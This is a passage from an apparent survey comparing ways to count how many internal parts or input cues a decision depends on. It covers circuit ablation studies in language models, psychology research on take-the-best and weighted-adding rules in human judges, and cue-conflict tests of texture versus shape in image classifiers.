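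The features also came from the residual stream, which contains everything the earlier layers have added, so removing one feature there can remove what many neurons contributed. Rewriting the stream as features left between 6% and 53% of its variation unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this remainder unchanged during ablation, so it could still carry information.

Learned features and neurons may often be the same thing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found many transcoder features whose weights closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these accounted for more than half of the feature activations. The study concludes that neurons are a better unit of analysis than researchers had assumed, but that the model also uses structure that no single neuron captures. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors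 in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sparse computation by neurons in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

A circuit for a whole task can also differ greatly from the circuit for one of its examples. Across the models Li and Subramani tested, neurons shared by at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. For whole heads and blocks, the share was 78 to 89%, depending on the scoring method, but these parts were much the same for every task. Removing one task's heads and blocks reduced performance on another task about as much as on the original task.

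In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. Ablating the 256 features that the task's examples had in common left its accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. The shared features probably represented the sentence template, and the features that selected the name differed between examples. A circuit size measured across a whole task can therefore leave out the parts that determine individual answers.

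### Models trained to have small circuits

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model with sparse activations on children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations can be active at any position.

The model gave the word "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that kept 95% of this probability when they set all the others to zero. Setting only those 11 to zero left 20% of it. These percentages are their versions of faithfulness and completeness, which are ratios of probabilities with no subtraction of the fully ablated model's result. For 14 of 15 other predictions, they found circuits of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

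The training allows at most 40 neurons to be active at each position, which limits how large these circuits can be. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary feed-forward block to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the ordinary block combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. Two blocks can therefore compute nearly the same function with very different numbers of neurons, so a neuron count partly reflects how many roles each neuron combines.

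Oskin also describes a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who made the connections sparse instead of the activations. They trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, which made the models somewhat less capable, and found circuits small enough to work out by hand. They confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient.

### Net and absolute totals for a single prediction

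Oskin counted the internal parts that produce individual predictions in ordinary models. The main model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 36,864 neurons and 9,216 attention channels, or 46,080 parts. The test covered 115 predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 30%.

Each part u makes a direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token:

κᵤ = aᵤ (cᵤ · r)

Here aᵤ is the part's activation, cᵤ is the pattern it adds to the stream, and r is the direction in the stream that raises that token's logit. The product cᵤ · r measures how far the pattern points in that direction. The contributions of all the parts add up to a net total, N.

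Some contributions are negative, which makes "90% of the total" ambiguous. Oskin ranked the parts and counted how many it took to reach 90% under three definitions of the total. The median was 53 parts for the net total, 11,974 for the sum of the positive contributions, and 23,971 for the sum of the absolute values of all contributions.

The number of neurons needed to account for 90% of a logit depends on how the total is calculated. In a made-up example, two neurons contribute 3 and 2 to a logit, 1,000 others contribute 0.01 each, and another 1,000 contribute −0.01 each. The small contributions cancel, so the net total is 5, and the first two neurons cover it. The positive contributions add up to 15, and reaching 90% of that takes 852 neurons. The absolute values add up to 25, and reaching 90% of that takes 1,752.

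The net count hardly depends on the choice of 90%. Using 80% instead reduced the median by about a fifth, and using 99% increased it by about as much. The unit matters more, because counting whole attention heads instead of channels reduced the median from 53 to 24. Predictions with a higher probability also used fewer parts, so the figure of 53 applies only to fairly confident predictions, and circuit sizes from studies with different confidence limits are not comparable.

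Oskin argues that the net total is the right one because the cancelling contributions are mostly housekeeping, such as carrying information from one layer to the next. To support this, Oskin fitted a fixed linear formula that predicts each layer's output from its input. The formula accounted for 74% of what a typical layer added to the stream, whatever token came next. That figure is the square root of the share of variance explained, which is about 55%. Replacing a single layer with the formula left the prediction unchanged in 92% of cases.

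Cancelling contributions can also be part of the calculation, as a small network for PARITY shows. Give it nine units, where unit 1 turns on if at least one cue is on, unit 2 if at least two are on, and so on up to nine. The output is

u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + u₅ − u₆ + u₇ − u₈ + u₉

With all nine cues on, five units contribute 1 and four contribute −1, for a net total of 1. One positive unit is enough to reach that total, so the net count is 1, while the absolute count is 9. The absolute count is right for this network and the net count is too low, because the output also depends on the four negative units. Without them, the output would be 5 for nine cues and 4 for eight, instead of 1 and 0.

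The cancelling contributions in Oskin's models may well be different, and the linear formula is evidence that many are. But the parts that make up 90% of the net total are not always enough to produce the prediction. In the original GPT-2, keeping only those parts preserved the predicted token in just half of the cases.

The net count can also fail when a part adds nearly the same pattern everywhere. In one of five successful training runs of the main model, four attention channels did this, and the net count fell to one or two. After Oskin subtracted each part's average contribution, the count rose to 94.

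### What happens when parts are removed

To find out how many parts a prediction needs, Oskin removed the parts that contributed most to it until the predicted token changed, which took a median of 13 parts. Removing the same number at random changed at most 5% of the predictions.

Those 13 parts are a necessary set, though individual parts may not be necessary on their own. A smaller necessary set may also exist, since the search went through the parts only in order of their contributions.

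The contributions add up, so removing a set of parts should lower the logit by the sum of their contributions. The actual drop was 42% of that sum for 4 parts, 50% for 16 and 47% for 64. Oskin attributes the difference to self-repair, an effect reported in earlier studies, in which the remaining parts compute something different after the removal. Some of the difference may instead come from the model's final step, which rescales the stream. Removing parts makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies every logit. For this reason, Oskin measures damage mainly by the predicted token's lead over its closest rival.

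Self-repair means that ablating parts one at a time can underestimate their importance, just as single flips missed every cue in TALLY and ANY-CUE.

The count of 53 also includes only the parts that write directly to the output, and each neuron among them has its own sources. Removing a neuron's eight strongest sources cut its activation to about a third, while removing eight random ones had almost no effect. When Oskin followed the sources back until no new ones appeared, the count grew from 53 to 736, or 1.6% of the model. Even this count is incomplete, because it covers only one position and does not trace what the attention channels read from earlier positions.

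### What happens when only a few parts are kept

Oskin then looked for small sets of parts that could produce the predicted token while every other part at that position was set to zero. The search starts with the necessary set. If the token does not appear, the search finds the part in the set whose contribution has fallen most and restores the parts that supply that part. Once the token returns, the search removes every part that isn't needed to produce it.

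The search began with 150 predictions. For 12% of them, the model predicted the same token even with every part at the position switched off, because the code for the current token was enough. Oskin excluded these, since the result couldn't be attributed to any circuit. For 115 of the remaining predictions, the search found a set of parts sufficient to produce the token, with a median size of eight. In the searches that failed, restoring an average of 489 parts did not recover the token.

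Eight parts chosen at random produced the token in none of the 115 cases, and the eight with the largest contributions produced it in 7%. The sets also depend on context. When Oskin kept the same parts in a different text, the model produced the original token only 7% of the time.

The sufficient set is smaller than the 53 parts behind 90% of the net total, partly because it only has to keep the predicted token ranked first, even if that token's probability is much lower than before. Setting the other parts to zero also removes their support for competing tokens, which can be considerable. In six models, the runner-up's net total was 63 to 84% of the predicted token's.

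The search also tests every step against an answer fixed in advance. The random sets show that eight arbitrary parts are not enough, but they don't rule out that the same kind of search could find eight parts that produce a token the model never predicted. A search over pixels did find subsets that supported randomly chosen labels. Until someone rules this out for internal parts, finding a sufficient set shows that its parts can produce the output without establishing that they did so in the intact model.

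The replacement value also affects the result. When Oskin filled in the removed parts using the linear formula, a different search found a median of 18 parts, compared with 16 for zeros. In other tests comparing zeros, averages and values from other inputs, the results for sufficient sets changed severalfold, while those for necessary sets barely changed. Oskin considers the results for necessary sets more reliable.

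### Several circuits for the same output

The eight parts are rarely the only set that works. Oskin repeated the search from a random starting set and usually found another sufficient set of about the same size. The average overlap between the two sets, measured as the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts in the two sets combined, was 0.31. About half of the pairs had at least half of their parts in common, but a fifth shared none.

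The circuit an analyst finds can also depend on the scoring method. Li and Subramani scored neurons on the same tasks with RelP and with a method based on integrated gradients. The two circuits for a task overlapped by only 0.16 on average, so it would be misleading to call either one "the" circuit.

In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a search program to find the alternatives. The program proposes several subsets at once and gets credit for the successful ones, except for duplicates and larger sets that contain another successful subset. Their tests included circuits in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

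Adding parts to a sufficient circuit can destroy the output, just as restoring more of an image can. Tsui and colleagues attribute this to the parts interfering with each other, and therefore accept a circuit if no single part can be dropped. Such a circuit is minimal in the same weak sense as the pixel subsets from backward selection.

### Circuit sizes in twelve other models

Oskin repeated the measurements on twelve models that other groups had trained, and the table gives the medians. The size of the necessary set is the number of top-ranked parts removed before the token changes, and the size of the sufficient set is the number kept when the search succeeds.

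| Model | Parts for 90%, net | Parts for 90%, absolute | Necessary set | Sufficient set | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 60 | 39,802 | 8 | 3 | 97 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71 | 55,140 | 8 | 4 | 71 of 150 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 | 134 of 150 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 76 | 62,299 | 14 | 2 | 100 of 150 |
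| Llama-3.2 1B | 101 | 63,285 | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 136 | 50,564 | 26 | 2 | 121 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 132 | 115,729 | 12 | 3 | 65 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 | 102 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

The absolute count is between 106 and 1,102 times the net count, so the result depends more on which total is used than on which model is measured. The net count generally grows with model size, but much more slowly than the number of parts does.

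The median size of a sufficient set ranges from 2 to 16 parts across models, and is 2 for the two largest. The search failed on almost half of the predictions by Qwen2.5 7B and on 60% of those by Llama-3.2 1B. The medians exclude these failures, so the true medians are higher if the search fails mostly on predictions that need many parts.

In Mistral 7B, two parts can be enough to produce the token, but changing the token took removing 34. ANY-CUE has the same pattern because its cues can replace each other. The comparison is only suggestive, because a better search might find fewer parts whose removal changes the token.

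In Gemma-3 1B, 49 of the 134 predictions for which the search succeeded needed only one part. In a similar sample from the same model, the tokens that needed only one part were mostly punctuation marks and common function words.

Which of two models uses more parts can also depend on the count. Oskin trained versions of the main model that differed only in how each neuron computes its activation. In the versions whose activation curves never reverse direction, the net count fell to between half and two thirds of the original. The necessary set also shrank, from 13 parts to a few, but the sufficient set grew from 8 parts to between 10 and 21.

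### Parts are not cues

A decision made by a small circuit can still depend on many cues, because one part can combine any number of them. The earlier policy that answers "bright" when the average of 1,000 pixels is above 0.5 depends on every pixel, but it needs only one unit to add them up and compare the total with a threshold.

A circuit can also have many parts but depend on only one cue. Suppose a loan policy uses only the applicant's age, and risk rises and falls with age along a curve with fifty bends. A network that builds this curve from straight segments can use one unit for each bend, giving it a circuit of fifty parts that all process age.

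The example policies show the same mismatch. In the table, all nine cues are on, and each unit turns on when enough of its inputs are on. PARITY uses the nine-unit network described above.

| Policy | Relevant cues | Units in the network | Units for 90%, net | Units for 90%, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-CUE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TALLY | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ANY-CUE | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PARITY | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

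No circuit count distinguishes ONE-CUE from TALLY or ANY-CUE, because each needs only one unit. A different network could implement ONE-CUE by copying cue 1 into fifty units and averaging them, which would raise the absolute count from 1 to 45 without changing the policy.

Real models also use many parts for one cue. In the agreement test by Arora and colleagues, the two openings in a pair differ by one word, and whether that word is singular or plural determines the verb's form. The circuit that processes this difference has about 200 neurons.

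Oskin's eight parts, by contrast, could carry the influence of hundreds of words. They are the only parts working at the position of the prediction, but the model processes all the earlier text normally, and any attention channels among the eight can bring in the results. The main model reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time.

To connect the two counts, an analyst has to change the cues and compare the circuit with the whole network. In the PARITY network, unit 1 alone is a sufficient circuit when all nine cues are on. Switching off one cue changes the network's output to 0, but the circuit still outputs 1. The circuit follows the ANY-CUE policy, because unit 1 stays on as long as any cue is on.

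## How studies of human judges tell few cues from many

In the PARITY example, a one-unit circuit gave the same output as the whole network on one input but followed a different policy. In studies of human judgment, by contrast, two people can make the same choice every time even though one considers a single cue and the other combines them all. To tell how many cues a person is using, psychologists fit models to people's decisions, record which facts people look up, and measure how long they take to answer.

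### Take-the-best, weighted adding and tallying

In much of this research, people choose between two options, for example by judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The cues are facts about the cities, such as whether each has a football team in the top league. A cue discriminates if it favours one option over the other.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, describe a rule called take-the-best. A person using it goes through the cues from the most to the least valid, stops at the first one that discriminates, and chooses the option it favours. If no cue discriminates, the person guesses. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives when it discriminates:

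v = R / (R + W)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers from that cue alone. For the 83 largest German cities, the football cue has a validity of 0.87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1, but it distinguishes the two cities in only 2% of pairs, so a person who starts with it usually has to check another cue.

Two other rules use every cue. In tallying, a person counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more. In weighted adding, the person weights each cue by its importance and chooses the option with the higher total.

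Suppose option A has only the most valid of three cues, and option B has only the other two. Take-the-best gives A, and tallying gives B by two to one. Weighted adding gives A if the weights are 4, 2 and 1 (a total of 4 against 3), but B if they are 4, 3 and 2 (5 against 4).

A rule is compensatory if several weaker cues can together outweigh a stronger one, as the 3 and 2 outweigh the 4 here. Take-the-best is non-compensatory, because no later cue can overturn the first one that discriminates. Weighted adding with weights of 4, 2 and 1 also produces a non-compensatory policy, because the weaker cues can never outweigh a stronger one. Psychologists still usually call weighted adding compensatory, whatever its weights.

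A rule's frugality is the average number of cues its user has to look up. In *One-Reason Decision Making*, Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) measured it for rules that had six cues available to judge which of two American cities has the higher homelessness rate. Take-the-best and a variant that goes through the cues in random order needed between 2.1 and 2.4 cues on average, while rules that add up the cues, with or without weights, used all six. Take-the-best was also more accurate than multiple regression on new cities, so accurate decisions are not evidence that someone uses many cues.

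### Fitting a model to many judgments

In policy capturing, a researcher collects one person's judgments of many cases and uses regression to find the cue weights that best reproduce those judgments. A weight near zero suggests the cue has little effect on how that person judges. The method needs only the cases and the decisions, so it also works on court archives.

Correlated cues make it harder to tell how many cues a person uses by fitting a model to their judgments. If two cues always match, the model fits equally well whether it gives all the weight to either one or splits it between them, so the data cannot show whether the person uses one cue or two.

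Stronger correlations between cues make the estimated weights less precise. With two cues whose correlation is r, the margin of error on each weight is 1/√(1 − r²) times as large as it would be if the cues were uncorrelated. For a correlation of 0.95, the factor is 3.2, so the researcher needs about ten times as many cases to estimate the weights equally well.

Correlated cues also make different measures of importance disagree. Suppose a judge bases fines only on the number of previous offences, and that number has a correlation of 0.6 with the offender's age. Age then also has a correlation of 0.6 with the fines, but its true regression weight is zero because the judge ignores it.

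*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) tested several measures on 14 people, who each judged cases with three different patterns of correlation among the cues. Simple correlations changed with the pattern, and so did standardized weights, which are rescaled by how much each cue varies. Raw regression weights, which give the expected change in the judgment per unit of change in a cue, did not change significantly. The study recommends raw weights for this reason, though with only 14 people it could have missed modest changes.

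### Recording what people look up

The other approach, process tracing, observes people while they decide. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) describes a stock-market game in which participants choose between companies using four yes-or-no cues. Each cue's value stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, sometimes for a fee. The researcher can record which cues the participant opened, in what order, and when the search stopped.

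The value of an unopened cue cannot affect the choice, so the number of opened cues is an upper limit on the number used. The number used may be lower, because people sometimes open a cue and then ignore it. Participants bought more information on average than take-the-best requires, and in one experiment 38% kept paying for a cue that was objectively useless.

Hiding the cues can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. When information was expensive, the choices of about 65% of participants fitted take-the-best, a much higher share than in other studies, and a follow-up experiment confirmed that the cost was responsible. Across 11 experimental conditions, take-the-best was also more common where it paid better relative to weighted adding, with a correlation of 0.83. The number of cues people use in such a game may therefore be a poor guide to how many they use elsewhere.

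When people rely on memory, researchers can't record which cues they click on, but response times give some indication of how many they use. Someone using take-the-best should take longer when the first discriminating cue is further down the list. Bröder and Gaissmaier found this pattern in 2007 among people whose choices fitted take-the-best.

Even a complete record of look-ups has more than one interpretation. People may switch between rules, or they may always gather evidence until it reaches a threshold. With a low threshold they would stop after one discriminating cue, as in take-the-best, and with a high one they would look up every cue. Bröder and Newell concede that the existing data could not distinguish a change of rule from a change of threshold.

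### Bail decisions, traffic offences and burglaries

Researchers have also tested these rules on professionals. In a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, magistrates decided whether to grant bail in realistic cases. In 2003 Dhami reported that a simple rule, the matching heuristic, predicted bail decisions better than a weighted sum of all the cues.

The matching heuristic checks up to k cues in a fixed order. Each cue has a critical value, which points towards a punitive decision such as refusing bail. The heuristic stops at the first cue that has its critical value and predicts a punitive decision. If none of the k cues does, it predicts a lenient one. This is the ANY-CUE policy applied to k cues, so the order affects how many cues are checked but not the prediction.

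Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, studied 639 closed cases from two traffic judges in Israel and could not reproduce Dhami's result. They coded 11 cues, including the seriousness of the offence, the driver's age and whether the driver came to court. They combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into one score and labelled the higher-scoring half of the cases punitive. They fitted each model to a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 50 times.

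The comparison depended on how the models were set up. Dhami had let the matching heuristic use whatever number of cues fitted best, while the weighted sum had to use them all. Dhami had also chosen critical values by the number of punitive decisions instead of their rate. If a court severely punished 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women, "male" would be the critical value, although the court severely punished women at a higher rate.

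With critical values chosen in Dhami's way, the weighted sum predicted the traffic judges' decisions significantly better than the matching heuristic did. When Leiser and Schatzberg used rates and let the number of cues vary in both models, the weighted sum was slightly but not significantly better. But the best version of the matching heuristic used an average of 1.7 cues, compared with 6.1 to 8.9 for the weighted sum.

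A model with two cues and a model with six or more can therefore fit the same decisions about equally well, so a good fit does not show how many cues the judges used. Versions of the matching heuristic predicted only 57 to 61% of these decisions correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The punishment score may partly explain this low accuracy, because it gave equal weight to fines, suspensions and prison terms. Leiser and Schatzberg acknowledge that the judges probably weighed them differently.

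In a 2009 study, Garcia-Retamero and Dhami asked experts (experienced burglars and police officers) and novices (graduate students) which of two homes was more likely to be burgled, given eight cues such as location and signs of care. Take-the-best was the best predictor of the experts' choices, and weighted adding was the best predictor of the students'. The two expert groups disagreed about which cues were important.

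*Strategy selection in decisions from givens* (Pachur, 2022) reports that the burglary study compared the rules by the share of choices each one predicted. The study therefore suggests that the experts' policy was close to non-compensatory, but does not show that they ignored the remaining cues.

### Decisions with all the information in view

A network receives all its inputs at once, so the closest human equivalent is a decision made with every cue visible. Some psychologists expected people to use all the cues here, because looking them up takes almost no effort. Pachur reviewed the studies and found that the share of people whose choices fitted a non-compensatory rule ranged from 0 to 81%. The share tended to be higher in studies with more cues, but those studies also tended to use different words or symbols for each cue.

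Pachur separated the two explanations in a pair of experiments. Participants chose the more valuable diamond in each of 120 pairs. The screen showed either four or eight on/off cues, such as size and colour, along with their importance. Some participants saw the same two symbols for every cue, while others saw different symbols for each cue. Pachur then used a statistical model to estimate each person's decision rule from their choices and response times.

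| Experiment | Cues | People | Weighted adding or tallying | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 8 | 40 | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 90% | 1.25% |
| 2 | 8 | 80 | 78.8% | 10% |

Take-the-best was more common with eight cues in both experiments, while the type of symbol had no clear effect. Pachur suggests that people can take in about four items at a glance but have to count larger numbers one by one. Response times fit this explanation. In the first experiment, people who combined the cues took more than three times as long with eight cues as with four, while the number of cues made little difference to how long users of take-the-best took.

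The percentages are less certain than they look, because the rules usually give the same answer. With four cues, weighted adding and take-the-best gave different answers for only 10 of the 120 pairs, so the model could distinguish them only by those ten choices and by response times. With eight cues, their answers differed for all 120 pairs in the first experiment but for only 18 in the second. Pachur acknowledges that the choice of pairs may therefore partly explain the fall in take-the-best from 45% to 10%. Participants in the second experiment also received more training and regular breaks.

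People whose choices fit take-the-best, a rule that stops at the first discriminating cue, may still take in later cues. Pachur cites three studies in which later cues affected such people's response times or confidence.

A quick decision does not reliably show that a person used few cues. In *Fast and effective*, 26 people compared job candidates on three to five qualities and took about 1.5 seconds per choice. The study concluded that 59% of them used weighted adding and 29% used take-the-best.

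Distraction doesn't necessarily make people use fewer cues either. In an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer where take-the-best paid slightly better, 60% of undistracted participants used it, compared with 26% of those who also had to count how often the number nine occurred in a stream of digits. Bröder and Newell conclude that people could easily combine the cues while distracted, and that working out which rule paid best was harder.

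### Different processes, identical choices

Sometimes a judge's choices cannot show whether they used a weighted sum of all the cues or take-the-best, which decides by the highest-ranked cue on which the options differ. Suppose two options have three on/off cues with weights of 4, 2 and 1. If cue 1 favours option A, it gives A a lead of 4, and the other two cues can reduce that lead by at most 3. If cue 1 is tied and cue 2 favours A, A leads by at least 2 − 1 = 1. If only cue 3 differs, it decides the choice. The weighted sum therefore always picks the same option as take-the-best.

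In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek states the general result that, for on/off cues, the two rules always agree if each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones.

Take-the-best and a weighted sum can be hard to tell apart even when the weights do not meet this condition. In *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2003) compared all 28 possible pairs of different options described by three on/off cues. If the two weaker cues together outweigh the strongest, the rules disagree on only one pair, in which one option has only the strongest cue and the other has only the two weaker ones. An experiment without that pair cannot distinguish the rules. Tests that set a network's cues against each other likewise need cases where the rules disagree.

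Real cases rarely provide such conflicts. Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, business and sport, then compared each sum with a rule that chose between two items using only the first cue on which they differed. The sum and the rule gave the same answer for a median of 85% of pairs, or 96% when every cue was converted to an on/off value. But on average, only 17% of the sums fitted to on/off cues had weights that guaranteed agreement with the rule.

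People can still make these identical choices through different processes. Suppose each of the three cues discriminates half the time, independently of the others. A person using take-the-best always looks up cue 1, needs cue 2 half the time, and needs cue 3 a quarter of the time, for an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 cues. A person calculating the weighted sum reads all three every time. Researchers who record only the cues and the choices cannot tell these two people apart, however many pairs they test.

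More detailed outputs, such as a person's confidence or a network's score, might reveal the influence of the later cues, because with weights of 4, 2 and 1, A can win by anything from 1 to 7 points. But this works only if the output reflects the size of the lead as well as its direction.

A learner can also arrive at a few-cue policy without ignoring any information. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* proves that take-the-best and tallying are both equivalent to a form of Bayesian inference that uses all the available information but starts from infinitely strong assumptions.

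The next table compares the number of cues that take-the-best needs with the size of the smallest proved sufficient subset. This subset contains the fewest cues that guarantee the decision whatever values the others take. A cue is a comparison of the two options on one property, and guessing counts as a separate decision.

| First cue that discriminates | Probability | Winner's lead in the weighted sum | Cues looked up by take-the-best | Smallest proved subset |
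|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 | 1/2 | 1 to 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue 2 | 1/4 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cue 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1/8 | 0 (guess) | 3 | 3 |

If cue 1 favours A, fixing cue 1 guarantees that A is chosen. If cue 1 is tied and cue 2 favours A, both must stay fixed, because a change in either could change the choice to B. The same reasoning gives three cues for the last two rows.

The smallest proved subset therefore averages 1.75 cues, the same number that take-the-best looks up on average. The weighted sum reads three cues, but its smallest proved subset also averages 1.75, because proved subsets depend only on the policy and the two policies are identical. The size of a proved subset shows how few cues are enough to fix the policy's decision, but it doesn't measure how many cues the underlying process reads.

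With take-the-best, the number of cues checked exactly matches the size of the smallest subset proved to guarantee the decision, but the matching heuristic can check more. If only the third cue has its critical value, a judge using the matching heuristic checks three cues before reaching a punitive decision. The third cue alone guarantees that decision, so the smallest subset contains one cue.

When someone stops searching early, the cues they have looked up always form a provably sufficient subset, because the choice would have been the same whatever the unseen cues were. Any process that follows the policy must therefore look up at least as many cues as the smallest such subset contains. Take-the-best looks up exactly that many on every decision, while a network that reads its whole input can look up far more.

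## Tests of cue use in vision models, game-playing agents and language models

Court records and choice experiments often lack cases where a few-cue rule and a many-cue rule give different answers. Researchers who study a trained network can create those cases. They name the cues in advance, such as the texture of an animal's coat or an opponent's position in a game. They edit these cues while trying to keep the input natural, and record how the network's decisions change.

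### Four designs

Suppose an image classifier may use texture, shape and colour. A removal test takes away one of these cues, for example by turning the photographs grey. A leave-only-one test takes away all but one. A conflict test makes two cues point to different classes, for example by giving a cat's shape the texture of an elephant's skin, and records which class the network chooses. A factorial experiment tests every combination of cue values, so it measures each cue's effect under every setting of the others.

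The table shows the results of three of these designs for the example policies. The removal and leave-only-one tests start from the input with all nine cues on. The factorial experiment uses all 512 inputs. A cue's average effect is the share of inputs with the cue on that give an output of 1, minus the same share for inputs with the cue off.

| Policy | Cues whose removal changes the decision | Cues that keep the decision alone | Average effect of a cue |
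|---|---|---|---|
| ONE-CUE | 1 | 1 | 1 for cue 1, 0 for the rest |
| TALLY | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| ANY-CUE | 0 | 9 | 0.004 |
| PARITY | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The removal test is the same as the single-flip count, so it misses every cue in TALLY and ANY-CUE. Adding the leave-only-one test helps. In TALLY, no single cue is necessary or sufficient, which is possible only if the decision depends on at least three cues. If it depended on two, removing one would be the same as leaving only the other, so the decision could not stay the same in the first test and change in the second.

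In a factorial experiment, a policy that relies on a few cues shows a few large effects, while one that adds up many cues shows many moderate effects. PARITY shows no average effects because each cue raises the output as often as it lowers it, so the analyst also has to look at how the cues interact. The number of combinations doubles with each added cue, so researchers often test only half of them to save time. For nine cues, the standard half contains either all the inputs with an odd number of cues on or all those with an even number, and PARITY gives the same output for all the inputs in that half.

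In any test design, examining one decision reveals only the cues that matter for that input. A classifier might recognize zebras by their stripes, lemons by their colour and bicycles by their outline, using three cues overall even though each decision depends on only one. Researchers therefore have to test many inputs and list every cue that affected at least one decision.

### Texture against shape

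Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. People and four convolutional networks sorted the images into 16 categories, such as cat, clock and elephant.

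When people chose one of the two matching categories, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The network ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time and the texture 77.9%. The other networks' texture choices ranged from 57.1% for AlexNet to 82.8% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out the many images for which the answer matched neither cue.

The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. It chose shape over texture in 81% of the conflicts between the two.

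A forced choice between two cues shows which one is stronger, but not how many the network uses. Suppose a network adds up evidence, with a weight of 4 for texture, 3 for shape and 2 for colour. Given a cat's shape, an elephant's texture and a neutral colour, it chooses "elephant" by 4 to 3. A network that uses only texture also chooses "elephant", and the two networks agree in every such conflict between shape and texture. Removing the texture from an ordinary photograph can distinguish them, because only the first network can still use shape and colour.

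A better test would set texture against shape and colour together. The network that adds up evidence would then choose the class that shape and colour indicate, by 5 to 4, which would show that its policy is compensatory. The texture-only network would still choose the class that texture indicates.

A split such as 78 to 22 is just as ambiguous. The network might use texture alone on 78% of the images and shape alone on the rest, or it might combine both on every image, with texture usually a little stronger.

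Geirhos and colleagues also ran leave-only-one tests. The networks recognized almost all the pictures that showed only a texture, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. The high score on textures is weak evidence, because Geirhos and colleagues had selected textures that all four networks classified correctly. The low scores may partly reflect unfamiliarity, since the networks had trained on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give this problem as their reason for using images with conflicting cues.

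### Suppressing one visual cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object to how the conflict images were made. The supposed texture cue also carried colour and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have steered them towards shape.

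Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time. To disrupt local shape, they cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories.

The first three columns of the table give the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept. The last column is the sum of the three losses. If removing texture loses 20% of the correct answers, texture was necessary for about a fifth of them, so the sum estimates how many of the three cues were necessary per image, on average.

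| Classifier | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | Necessary cues per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 0.3 |
| MobileNetV3 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 0.5 |
| CLIP ViT | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 0.3 |

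Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this dependence. They suggest that such training encourages networks to use a broader range of features. That fits the last column, since a network with more substitutes for each cue has fewer necessary cues. CLIP ViT, a transformer trained on pictures with captions, has about 0.3 necessary cues per image. This figure counts only the cues whose removal changes the decision, so the model can use more cues than that. Most of its decisions stay the same when any one of the three cues is removed, either because other cues also support them or because the removal left enough of the cue behind.

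For the older networks, the averages do not show whether the images that fail without texture are the same ones that fail without local shape. Only MobileNetV3's losses are large enough to show that some images fail under more than one of the three edits. They add up to 116% of its correct answers, so at least 8% of those answers must have failed under two or more edits.

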